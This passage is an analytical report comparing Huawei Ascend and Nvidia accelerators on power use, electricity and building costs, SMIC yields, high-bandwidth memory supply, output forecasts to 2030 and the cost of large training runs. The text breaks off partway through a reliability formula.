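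| Chip and system | kW per chip | kW per PFLOPS, BF16 | kW per PFLOPS, FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, CloudMatrix 384 | 1.4 | 1.9 | no FP8 |
| Ascend 950DT, Atlas 950 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia B200, GB200 rack | 1.9 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Nvidia B300, GB300 rack | 2.1 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

On these figures, the 950DT uses more power per unit of peak compute in BF16 than the chip it replaces. A developer saves power only by moving to FP8, and the saving is 11%. The GB300 needs about a quarter as much power as the 950DT for the same peak compute in either format.

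Cunningham's estimates for inference are much more favourable to Huawei, with a 950DT using about as much energy per generated token as a GB300 and a 910C using about three times as much. The gap is smaller than in training because generating an answer depends mainly on memory bandwidth, where the GB300 leads by only a factor of two, so most of its extra arithmetic circuits sit idle. Pre-training keeps those circuits busy, and Nvidia's newer manufacturing process lets them do each operation with less energy.

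Cunningham's estimate is hard to reconcile with the power figure for Huawei's cabinet, though. The same analysis estimates that a GB300 is about three times as fast as a 950DT in inference. For the two to use equal energy per token, a 950DT would have to draw only 0.6 to 0.7 kilowatts, including its share of the system's power. Huawei's 950PR card alone draws 0.6 kilowatts, according to TrendForce. At the 1.6 kilowatts implied by the cabinet figure, the 950DT would use more than twice as much energy per token as the GB300. The cabinet's 100 kilowatts may be a maximum that it seldom reaches, and only measurements from working systems would settle the question.

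Training on the 950DT uses more energy than training on the GB300 under either power figure. If it takes eight to ten 950DTs to replace one GB300, a run uses 6 to 7.5 times as much electricity at Huawei's cabinet figure, and roughly 2.5 to 3.4 times as much at the power draw that Cunningham's estimate implies. If developers can train in FP8 on the 950DT and the ratio drops to 5.4 chips, these multiples fall to about 4 and 1.7. The calculations assume steady power use. Chips draw less power while they wait, but they and the optical links still draw some.

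### A year's electricity bill

DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Ascends shows how much this costs. Running at 23 megawatts for a year, they would use about 201 gigawatt-hours:

23 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 201,000 MWh

At an assumed industrial tariff of $0.08 (about 0.58 yuan) per kilowatt-hour, the electricity bill would be $16 million. Some Chinese local governments subsidise electricity for users of domestic chips, which would reduce the bill.

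A cluster of 16,000 chips needs about 42 CloudMatrix systems, which cost $344 million at the reported $8.2 million each. Spread evenly over four years, that is $86 million a year, so electricity adds 19% to the yearly hardware cost.

The size of the equivalent Nvidia fleet depends on the workload. Liang's ratio of four to one is reasonable for inference and gives 4,000 Blackwells, while a ratio of eight to one for pre-training gives 2,000. The table uses the GB300's assumed power draw and a price of $50,000 per Nvidia chip, which is a quarter more than Epoch AI's B300 price in order to cover networking, as the CloudMatrix price does. All three fleets are charged the Chinese electricity tariff.

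| | 16,000 Ascend 910Cs | 4,000 GB300s (inference) | 2,000 GB300s (training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 23 MW | 8.3 MW | 4.2 MW |
| Electricity per year | $16 million | $5.8 million | $2.9 million |
| Hardware per year | $86 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| Electricity as a share of hardware cost | 19% | 12% | 12% |
| Total | $102 million | $56 million | $28 million |

For training, the Ascend fleet costs 3.4 times as much as the Nvidia fleet in hardware alone and 3.7 times as much with electricity. Electricity raises the ratio by only about 6%, and the increase is the same for inference because each fleet's electricity cost remains the same share of its hardware cost. A different tariff would have little effect on the ratio. The Ascend fleet's electricity bill would match the yearly cost of its hardware only at $0.43 per kilowatt-hour, more than five times the assumed tariff.

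The cost of buildings, substations and cooling equipment also rises with power use. If these cost $8 million per megawatt and last 15 years, they add about $12 million a year for the Ascend fleet and $2.2 million for the Nvidia training fleet. Including them raises the cost ratio to about 3.8. Cooling also uses electricity, which would increase the bills for both fleets.

Power matters more if Ascends are cheap. A 950DT priced at $20,000 costs $5,000 a year over four years, and its electricity costs about $1,100 a year, or 22% as much. If the real price is nearer $10,000, as Huawei's revenue suggests, electricity costs 44% as much as the chip. Including electricity would then widen Nvidia's advantage per dollar by about a quarter, although the total cost penalty would still be smaller than if the chip cost $20,000.

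### Power as a limit

An actor that can afford the electricity may still be unable to get enough of it at one site, though this is seldom the main constraint in China. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips rather than power, having added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. That is more than 80 gigawatts a year. The 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would together draw a little over 2 gigawatts, at 1.5 kilowatts each.

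DeepSeek's plans support this argument. The company plans to build a one-gigawatt campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, about 350 kilometres from Beijing, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026). It reportedly wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there. Based on Huawei's figure for power use per cabinet, these would draw 250 megawatts, a quarter of the planned capacity. Filling the order could take more than a year, depending on Huawei's output, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). DeepSeek currently plans to use the chips for inference, where they are closest to Nvidia's in performance, and not for training.

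The limit is tighter for a company outside China with a fixed grid connection. A 100-megawatt site could run about 48,000 GB300s or, at Huawei's cabinet figure, 64,000 Ascend 950DTs. For pre-training, those 950DTs would do the work of only 6,400 to 8,000 GB300s, so the site would lose more than four fifths of its training capacity. Even at the lower power draw that Cunningham's estimate implies, it would lose at least 60%. The company would have to wait several times as long for each run or obtain several times as much power, and a new grid connection can take years.

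## Yield, memory supply and how many chips exist

China has electricity to spare but too few chips, and a shortage is a different kind of penalty from a high price. A developer with a large budget can pay double for each chip and still finish a training run. But when factories can make only a fixed number of chips, outbidding another buyer doesn't increase the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Huawei can make 300,000 chips in a year and developers want 500,000 at $20,000 each. The price rises until developers want only 300,000. A rich developer who wants 50,000 can still get them all, but other projects then have to do without. The shortage therefore caps how much training all developers together can move to chips the mandates don't cover, even if the higher price deters nobody who has enough money.

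The shortage pushed prices up in 2026. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months before, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The last column of the table shows how many times as much compute a dollar buys on a $40,000 B300 as on each chip. It uses FP8 for every chip except the 910C, which has to use BF16.

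| Card | Early 2026 (yuan) | September 2026 (yuan) | September price in dollars | Gap per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | not on sale | over 250,000 | about $37,300 | 4.7 |
| 950PR | about 60,000 | over 80,000 | about $11,900 | 1.5 |
| 910C | about 90,000 | over 110,000 | about $16,400 | 2.7 |

The 950DT's quoted price is nearly double the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed, which widens the gap in FP8 compute per dollar from 2.5x to 4.7x. Large customers may pay less, but a price of $10,000 now looks very unlikely.

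The new prices also explain most of the mismatch between Huawei's revenue and estimates of its output. At early-2026 prices, the 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year would bring in about $12.5 billion. Huawei forecast $12 billion in the spring, before it had any 950DTs to deliver.

One Reuters source said that Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its GPU shipments to ByteDance this year, to 100,000. To help meet the order, Iluvatar diverted GPUs it had set aside for its own use.

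### Yield and die size

Factories print dies in a grid on round silicon wafers, and each wafer has microscopic defects scattered across it. The yield is the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random and a single one ruins a die, then

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a 70% yield falls to 49%.

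Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor. If 70% of these dies work, the wafer has about one defect for every 384 mm². An 800 mm² die, close to the largest that lithography machines can print, would then have 2.1 defects on average, and only 12% of such dies would work. The 70% is an assumption, so the table also shows results for phone die yields of 50% and 85%.

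| Die | Area | Phone die at 50% | At 70% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | about 400 mm² | 13% | 35% | 62% |
| Ascend 910C (one of two) | about 665 mm² | 3% | 18% | 45% |
| Largest printable die | 800 mm² | 2% | 12% | 39% |

The Ascend 910C and 950 each have two processor dies. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the 950's dies smaller because they depend much more on SMIC's process, which is less mature than that of TSMC, the maker of many of the 910C's dies. In the middle case, the smaller die size doubles the yield, and more dies fit on a wafer.

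The cost of a working die follows from the yield:

cost per good die = wafer cost ÷ (dies per wafer × yield)

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm² or 80 of 665 mm², allowing for waste at the edge. At yields of 35% and 18%, about 50 of the smaller dies work but only 14 of the larger ones. That is enough for 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. Assuming a wafer costs $15,000, a good die costs about $300 for the 950 and $1,060 for the 910C. Each 950 is slower in BF16 than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides about 2.6 times as much BF16 compute as a wafer of 910Cs.

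Even the larger dies add only about $2,100 to the cost of a 910C that sells for $16,400. The 950's two dies would cost about $1,600 in the 50% case. So unless yields are extremely low, bad yields at SMIC affect an Ascend's price much less than they affect the number of chips SMIC can make.

The formula is too pessimistic in that a chipmaker can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest, as Huawei may be doing with the 950DT variant that has fewer matrix cores. But packaging causes further losses. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of attempts to join the processors and memory succeed.

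### SMIC's undisclosed yields

SMIC doesn't publish its yields on advanced chips, and outside estimates are weak. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis call the yields "poor" and blame an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. Blablová and Rahman's estimate that fewer than half of SMIC's chips work fits a wide range of defect densities. A 50% yield would imply 79% on the phone die if it applied to the 950's dies, or 87% if it applied to the 910C's.

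Huawei's past output is poor evidence of what SMIC can produce, because much of Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025 used dies made by TSMC. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these Ascend dies in violation of export controls. McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the dies in the 910B and 910C. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs.

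In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity, up from 93.7% in the second, and its gross margin reached 29.9%, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). These figures don't establish its yield on advanced chips, because utilization counts wafers, so a full factory can still throw away most of its dies, and because both figures cover everything SMIC makes. Its total capacity equals about 500,000 standard 300 mm wafers a month, and Patel and colleagues expected only 60,000 of them to be 7 nm or better in 2026.

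SMIC attributed the growth in AI-related demand partly to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*), so much of its growth may have little to do with accelerators. SMIC has shifted capacity towards Chinese customers. In August it told customers to expect "fairer pricing" (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its factories are almost full, so in the short run it can make more of one product only by making less of another.

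### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

For now, most analysts think Huawei runs out of memory before it runs out of processor dies. A 910C needs two processor dies and eight 16 GB stacks of HBM. A 96 GB 950DT needs two dies and four 24 GB stacks. Whichever component is scarcer sets the output:

chips ≤ min(working dies ÷ 2, working stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Huawei can't turn extra processor dies into finished Ascends without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC alone could make the dies for almost 1.5 million Ascends in 2025, but that Huawei would finish only 805,000 because of a shortage of HBM. They also point out that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, not those on lithography or access to TSMC.

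Huawei has so far relied on foreign memory. On 2 December 2024, the United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with full compliance required by the end of the month. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. According to Patel and colleagues, China obtained 13 million foreign stacks in total, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of this stockpile went to Huawei and subtracts what the company used up to the end of 2025. The remainder would be enough for about 280,000 910Cs. Huawei's use of smuggled memory in 2025 would have saved enough stockpiled stacks for another 150,000, bringing the 2026 total to 430,000. Making those chips would use up the stockpile. It couldn't have supplied the 950DT anyway, since most of it is HBM2E, an older generation too slow for that chip.

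Huawei then depends on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, chiefly CXMT. Smuggled HBM costs Chinese chipmakers several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Epoch AI values HBM at $15 per gigabyte, an estimate it calls very conservative. At that price, the memory in a 96 GB 950DT costs $1,440. At five times that price, it would cost $7,200, far more than the processor dies.

CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, a much newer type, to several Chinese chip designers and planned to begin limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20% to 30% of its output works, against about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix of South Korea, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). High yields are hard to reach because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If layers were the only source of failure in a stack of eight, a 25% yield would mean that 84%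 of layers worked, and a 70% yield would require 96%. At SK Hynix's yield, CXMT would get almost three times as much HBM from the same wafers.

A manufacturer would not normally start production with such a low yield, but CXMT is doing so because its customers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. In this case, high prices are creating some additional supply. But the new memory will cost more than foreign HBM3E, and in tests it performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Four ordinary HBM3 stacks, at about 0.8 TB/s each, would give Huawei's 950DT about 3.3 TB/s instead of the announced 4 TB/s. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts possible mass production in 2027.

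CXMT has the money to expand. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times as much as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). The company attributed the growth to greater output from its three factories and a shortage that has raised the price of ordinary memory since 2025. The shortage also gives CXMT a reason not to convert production to HBM too quickly, because it can sell the same wafers as ordinary memory at high prices.

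### Slower memory

Huawei can avoid the HBM shortage by using slower memory, as it did with the LPDDR-like modules in the 950PR. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT announced two new LPDDR5X chips with higher capacities in September.

Buyers pay about $25,000 more for the 950DT than for the 950PR, which has the same processor but slower memory. That difference is several times what the memory could plausibly cost, so most of it is probably a scarcity premium.

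The 950PR could therefore be a cheap way to pre-train. On paper it needs 625 operations per byte to reach its peak FP8 speed, the same as a B300, so limited bandwidth should slow it no more than it slows Nvidia's chip. At a 950PR price of $11,900, the B300 offers only 1.5 times as much FP8 compute per dollar, or about 1.9 times if the slower speed of the 950PR card now on sale carries over to FP8. But no large training run on the 950PR is publicly known.

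Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later Ascend chips will use slow memory, although plans can change when memory is scarce. The 960PR may be an exception if it follows the 950PR's design.

### Ascend and Nvidia output in 2026

Epoch AI adds up the sources of memory and estimates 1.5 million Ascends for 2026. It converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak FP8 speed by the H100's, except for the 910C, where it uses 16-bit speed. The last column applies this method to each row.

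| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | foreign stockpile and smuggling | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggling | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total for Huawei's production that year is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would therefore make as much compute in two weeks as Huawei does in a year. Huawei's 320,000 training chips, the 950DTs, equal less than three days of Nvidia's output. These comparisons all use peak compute.

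The total is more reliable than the breakdown. It matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, and even at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. The smuggling estimate is speculative because it treats unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as sales of smuggled HBM. The 950DT count also includes chips that customers may not receive until 2027.

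Older chips add to the stock. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025. With the 2026 estimate, the total is about 2.8 million chips in three years, or roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Together they would equal less than a month of Nvidia's current output. The true number may be lower, since the lowest estimate for 2025, given by the US Commerce Department that June, was 200,000.

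Few of these chips are available to new buyers. DeepSeek alone plans to buy 160,000 950DTs, half of the estimated 2026 output.

### Forecasts to 2030

The next table compares forecasts of Huawei's output. The H100-equivalents for Patel and colleagues and for McGuire come from applying Epoch AI's conversion to their chip counts.

| Forecast | Year | Ascends | H100-equivalents | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
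| Patel and colleagues, low | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 0.2 million | Chinese HBM only |
| McGuire, median | 2026 | 1 million | 0.6 million | growth from 400,000 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 0.9 million | all sources of memory |
| McGuire, high | 2026 | 2 million | 1.3 million | double the median |
| Patel and colleagues, high | 2026 | over 5 million | 3.8 million | HBM for every processor die |
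| McGuire, both cases | 2027 | 2–4 million | 1–2 million | output doubles |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | – | about 1 million | Chinese HBM only |
| Epoch AI, heavy smuggling | 2028 | – | about 11 million | ten times as much smuggled HBM as domestic |
| Epoch AI, optimistic | 2030 | – | 12–18 million | 18-fold growth in wafers for HBM |

Epoch AI's main projection for 2028 is barely higher than its estimate for 2026, because the 2028 figure leaves out the stockpile, smuggling and slower memory. The projection uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In the projection, Huawei's share of this memory falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it.

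Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each capacity figure only at the end of the year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If CXMT expanded earlier in each year, Huawei would get its chips sooner.

By 2028, Nvidia would be making almost 100 million H100-equivalents a year, about 100 times Huawei's output from Chinese HBM, down from nearly 200 times in 2026. The ratio falls because Nvidia's lead in usable memory shrinks from 73 times to 11 times as CXMT expands and improves its yields. Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, which partly offsets this.

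Huawei now plans to release the 960DT early, but that would do little to increase this total. The 960DT uses 288 GB of memory, three times as much as a 96 GB 950DT, but is only twice as fast, so a fixed supply of HBM would provide a third less compute if it went into 960DTs.

In theory, smuggling could raise output far more. If smuggled HBM amounted to ten times domestic supply, Huawei's output would rise to 11% of Nvidia's in 2028, but the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

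The 2030 scenario is the roughest. It assumes that China starts two million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. Epoch AI estimates that the chip will have 384 GB of memory and deliver 16 PFLOPS in FP4, based on past trends. Huawei's output in 2030 would still be at most 18% of Nvidia's projected output in 2028.

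Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make five million chips if it had HBM for every die. They agree with Epoch AI that memory is the limit, and their forecast with Chinese HBM alone is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. The forecasts differ on how much memory Huawei gets from elsewhere and, once memory is plentiful, on how many good dies SMIC can supply.

The yield formula gives a rough check on the five million figure. To reach it at an 18% yield, SMIC would have to use all 60,000 of its advanced wafers a month for 910C dies. If Huawei got only 20,000 wafers a month, the yield would have to be about 52%. The 950's smaller dies are much easier to supply. The 1.07 million 950s in the 2026 estimate need about 4,400 wafers a month at a 35% yield, or 12,000 at 13%.

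Other designers want those wafers too. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than Chinese firms' ability to design chips. That is compatible with a memory shortage, since Huawei could have more dies than it has memory for while smaller firms wait for wafers. Huawei may ease the wafer shortage with its own factories. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the combined production of these plants could exceed SMIC's in 2026.

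Even if memory becomes plentiful, the supply of processor dies could limit production later in the decade. The chips in the 2030 scenario would be about eight times as fast in FP8 as a 950. If SMIC's expected 20% gain in density were the only reduction in the silicon needed, each chip would require about 13 dies of 400 mm². At a 35% yield, making 3 to 4.5 million of these chips would take 66,000 to 99,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expect SMIC to have 80,000 advanced wafers a month for all its customers in 2027.

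## What a large run would cost on each kind of chip

How much a shortage of dies and memory matters depends on the size of the run. At the lower end, pre-training Kimi K3, released in July 2026, took about a twentieth of the computing of the largest known run. Yet Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that it led every closed model in a blind coding comparison within hours of its launch.

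Cunningham puts K3's pre-training at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs or about five days on 50,000 GB300s. That is 2.45 million chip-days on Huawei's hardware and 250,000 on Nvidia's. If the owner writes off each chip evenly over four years, or 1,460 days, then

chip cost of a run = chip-days × price per chip ÷ 1,460

At Epoch AI's assumed prices, a 950DT costs $13.70 a day and a GB300 $27.40. The run therefore uses up $34 million worth of Ascends or $7 million worth of Nvidia chips. The Ascend figure is 4.9 times the Nvidia figure, but only $27 million higher. At the price Huawei was quoting in September, about $37,300 a chip, the Ascend figure rises to $63 million, or 9.1 times the Nvidia figure.

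If Moonshot used twice as much text as Cunningham assumes, every dollar figure would double and the ratios would stay the same.

The five-day estimate for Nvidia is a theoretical best case at 44% of BF16 peak, while the Ascend estimate assumes 30% MFU and almost a third of the time lost. The next table corrects for this difference in assumptions in two steps.

| Assumption for the GB300s | Days on 50,000 chips | Chip cost | Ratio, 950DT at $20,000 | Ratio, 950DT at $37,300 |
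|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical best case | 5 | $7 million | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Same lost time as the Ascends | 7.3 | $10 million | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Same lost time and same MFU | 10.8 | $15 million | 2.3 | 4.2 |

In the last row, both clusters deliver the same share of their peak, so the ratio equals the gap in BF16 compute per dollar. The middle row is the most realistic for a well-run Nvidia cluster, and the calculations below use it as the base case. In that row, each chip delivers 31% of its peak, which a developer could also reach with an MFU of 34% and 90% productive time.

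### Electricity, networking, buildings and porting

The full cost adds $5,000 of networking for each Ascend and $10,000 for each GB300, a quarter of the assumed chip price in both cases. Power draw is 1.6 kilowatts per Ascend and 2.1 per GB300, at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and other overheads add 14% to the electricity, the figure Epoch AI uses for AI data centres. Buildings cost $8 million per megawatt and last 15 years. That is midway between the $6 million for China and $10 million for the United States in ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*

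| Cost of a K3-scale run ($ million) | 950DT at $20,000 | 950DT at $37,300 | GB300 at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 33.6 | 62.6 | 10.0 |
| Networking | 8.4 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| Electricity and cooling | 8.6 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Buildings | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Total | 56 | 85 | 15 |
| Ratio to GB300 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 1 |

The extra items raise the ratio only from 3.4 to 3.7 at the lower Ascend price, and they reduce it at the higher price, because chips become a smaller share of the total cost. Local prices would help Huawei slightly. The ratio at $20,000 falls to 3.3 when ChinaTalk's Chinese figures for construction and electricity are used for Ascend and its US figures for Nvidia.

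These totals omit interest, maintenance and staff. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt US data centre includes them and gives $8.5 million per megawatt a year, which would be about $17,900 for each GB300, compared with the $15,300 implied by the table. Raising both clusters' totals by about a sixth to cover the difference would not change the ratio between them.

The nearest check for Ascend sites is Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI projects that a new building there will add about 76,000 950DTs, 135 megawatts and $5.1 billion of capital cost by early 2028. That is $67,000 per chip, including the building, compared with $37,800 in the table's first column and $55,100 in its second. This is only weak support for the higher price, because Epoch AI evidently estimates cost from power and not from what Ascends sell for. Its estimates come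 to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of the site and at a second Ascend campus it tracks.

ChinaTalk's own figures imply a much smaller penalty. It compares a 400-megawatt site in China full of Ascend-based CloudMatrix 384 systems with an American one full of GB200s, each running for three years. Its costs add up to $6.9 billion for the Chinese site and $10.4 billion for the American one, which has almost twice the usable computing power. The Chinese site therefore costs 1.3 times as much per unit of computing power.

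Most of the disagreement comes from ChinaTalk's assumption that training does 200 operations for each byte fetched from memory. At that ratio, the GB200 reaches 64% of its peak and the 910C reaches 82%. Pre-training usually does more operations per byte. ChinaTalk also leaves out failures and slow software, and the 910C it uses offers more BF16 compute for its price than the 950DT. The 1.3 figure is better read as a lower bound for a buyer in China whose workload depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

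The cost of porting is harder to estimate because the effort varies so much. The $1.5 million for ten engineers over half a year hardly changes the total, but a hundred engineers for a year, at the same annual rate of $300,000 each, would cost $30 million and raise the ratio from 3.7 to 5.7. A first attempt that fails halfway would add another $28 million. For a newcomer to Ascend doing one K3-scale run, mistakes and engineering could cost as much as the chips, though a developer who already has working software would pay little of this.

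Some developers have no prospect of buying a GB300. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of training Chinese models on rented H800s, the slower-linked version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. They assume an MFU of 15% to 35% and a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. By their formula, a K3-scale run would cost between $29 million and $135 million, with a middle value of about $62 million. The middle value is within the 950DT's range of $56 million to $85 million, so the 950DT's cost penalty relative to rented H800s may be close to zero.

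### The capital outlay

Charging a run for only 49 days of a cluster's life assumes that someone uses the cluster the rest of the time. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs costs about $1.9 billion to build at the lower chip price, or $2.8 billion at September's price. A developer could finish the run in the same 49 days with only about 7,400 GB300s, which cost $0.5 billion including networking and buildings. A developer with a single project and no way to sell the computing time afterwards would therefore pay at least $1.4 billion more to use 950DTs, instead of $41 million more.

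A developer can reduce its outlay by allowing more time for the run. Cunningham calculates that about 27,000 950DTs could finish the run in 90 days, while finishing in 30 days would require 81,000. Both options use the same number of chip-days.

### From the final run to the whole programme

Spending figures from three companies broadly support Cunningham's estimate that the final run takes a fifth or less of a programme's compute. Denain and Wu compared the training compute of released models with the spending that two Chinese companies disclosed when they went public, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

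| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model whose size Denain and Wu had to guess. Without that model family, the share drops to 12.2%.

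If the final run accounts for a fifth of the programme's cost, a K3-scale programme costs about $76 million on GB300s and $281 million on 950DTs at $20,000 each. If it accounts for a tenth, both figures double, and the difference grows from $205 million to $410 million.

Applying the pre-training ratio to all of the work overstates the penalty. Generating synthetic data and reinforcement-learning answers is inference, for which Cunningham rates a GB300 as equal to about three 950DTs, compared with seven in the base case for pre-training. Including power and buildings, the cost ratio for inference is about 1.7. If half of the work outside the final run were inference, the Ascend programme would cost about $221 million, or 2.9 times as much as the Nvidia one. Small experiments also lose less time to failures than a run on 50,000 chips.

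A developer that follows others can also skip some of the exploring by reading the leaders' papers or training on their models' output. Anthropic accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Epoch AI is more sceptical elsewhere, arguing that both Chinese firms still spend far more on experiments than on final runs.

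The programme would occupy 50,000 950DTs for about eight months if the final run accounted for a fifth of its chip-days, or 100,000 for the same time if it accounted for a tenth. Cunningham similarly estimates that it would take 50,000 to 100,000 chips of this class for a large part of a year. That is roughly a sixth to a third of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A well-connected Chinese company could obtain that many, but only a few companies could do so in the same year.

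### A run at the frontier

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 21 times as much as K3. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but their developers haven't published the figures. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the last column below adds one year of growth at that rate.

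| | K3-scale (2.4 × 10²⁵) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) | One year's growth (2.5 × 10²⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on GB300s | $15 million | $0.3 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Cost on 950DTs at $20,000 | $56 million | $1.2 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Cost on 950DTs at $37,300 | $85 million | $1.8 billion | $8.9 billion |
| GB300s for a four-month run | 3,000 | 63,000 | 320,000 |
| 950DTs for a four-month run | 20,000 | 425,000 | 2.1 million |
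| Share of Huawei's 2026 output of 950DTs | 6% | 133% | 660% |

Repeating Grok 4's training run on Ascends would cost about $0.9 billion more than on GB300s, or $1.5 billion more at September's prices. The leading developers could afford this. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the run would need 425,000 Ascend 950DTs, and no one can buy that many because it is a third more than Huawei's entire output this year. The equivalent run on Nvidia hardware would need 63,000 chips, which Nvidia makes in about four days.

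Chip supply becomes a bigger obstacle than money somewhere between the first two columns. Huawei's entire 2026 output of 950DTs could complete about 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. A developer that secured a tenth of those chips could complete about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, 50% more than K3's training run. With DeepSeek's planned 160,000 chips, a Grok 4-scale run would take over ten months.

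A large run could also use older Ascends. The Horinger site already holds 910Bs and 910Cs equivalent to 81,000 H100s. If they delivered 21% of their 16-bit peak, as in the base case, a run the size of Grok 4 would occupy the whole site for almost a year. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a second campus, possibly used by ByteDance, with the equivalent of 123,000 H100s, where the same run would take about seven and a half months. Epoch AI projects that this campus will reach the equivalent of 388,000 H100s by the third quarter of 2027, which would cut the time to under two and a half months. Reaching that capacity with 910Cs alone would take about 510,000 of them, more than Huawei is expected to make in 2026, so the owner would probably have to wait for newer chips.

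Frontier runs will be larger by then. Before 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents at once. All the Ascends that Huawei has shipped since the start of 2024 add up to about 1.6 million.

The 425,000 figure is also optimistic about reliability. It supposes that a cluster more than eight times the size of Meituan's would lose no larger a share of its time. Suppose instead that the base case's lost time all comes from failures that halt the whole cluster, and that each chip fails as often in a large cluster as in a small one. Failures then become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips, and the cluster's useful output is

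useful output = N ÷ (1 + N ÷ 110,000)

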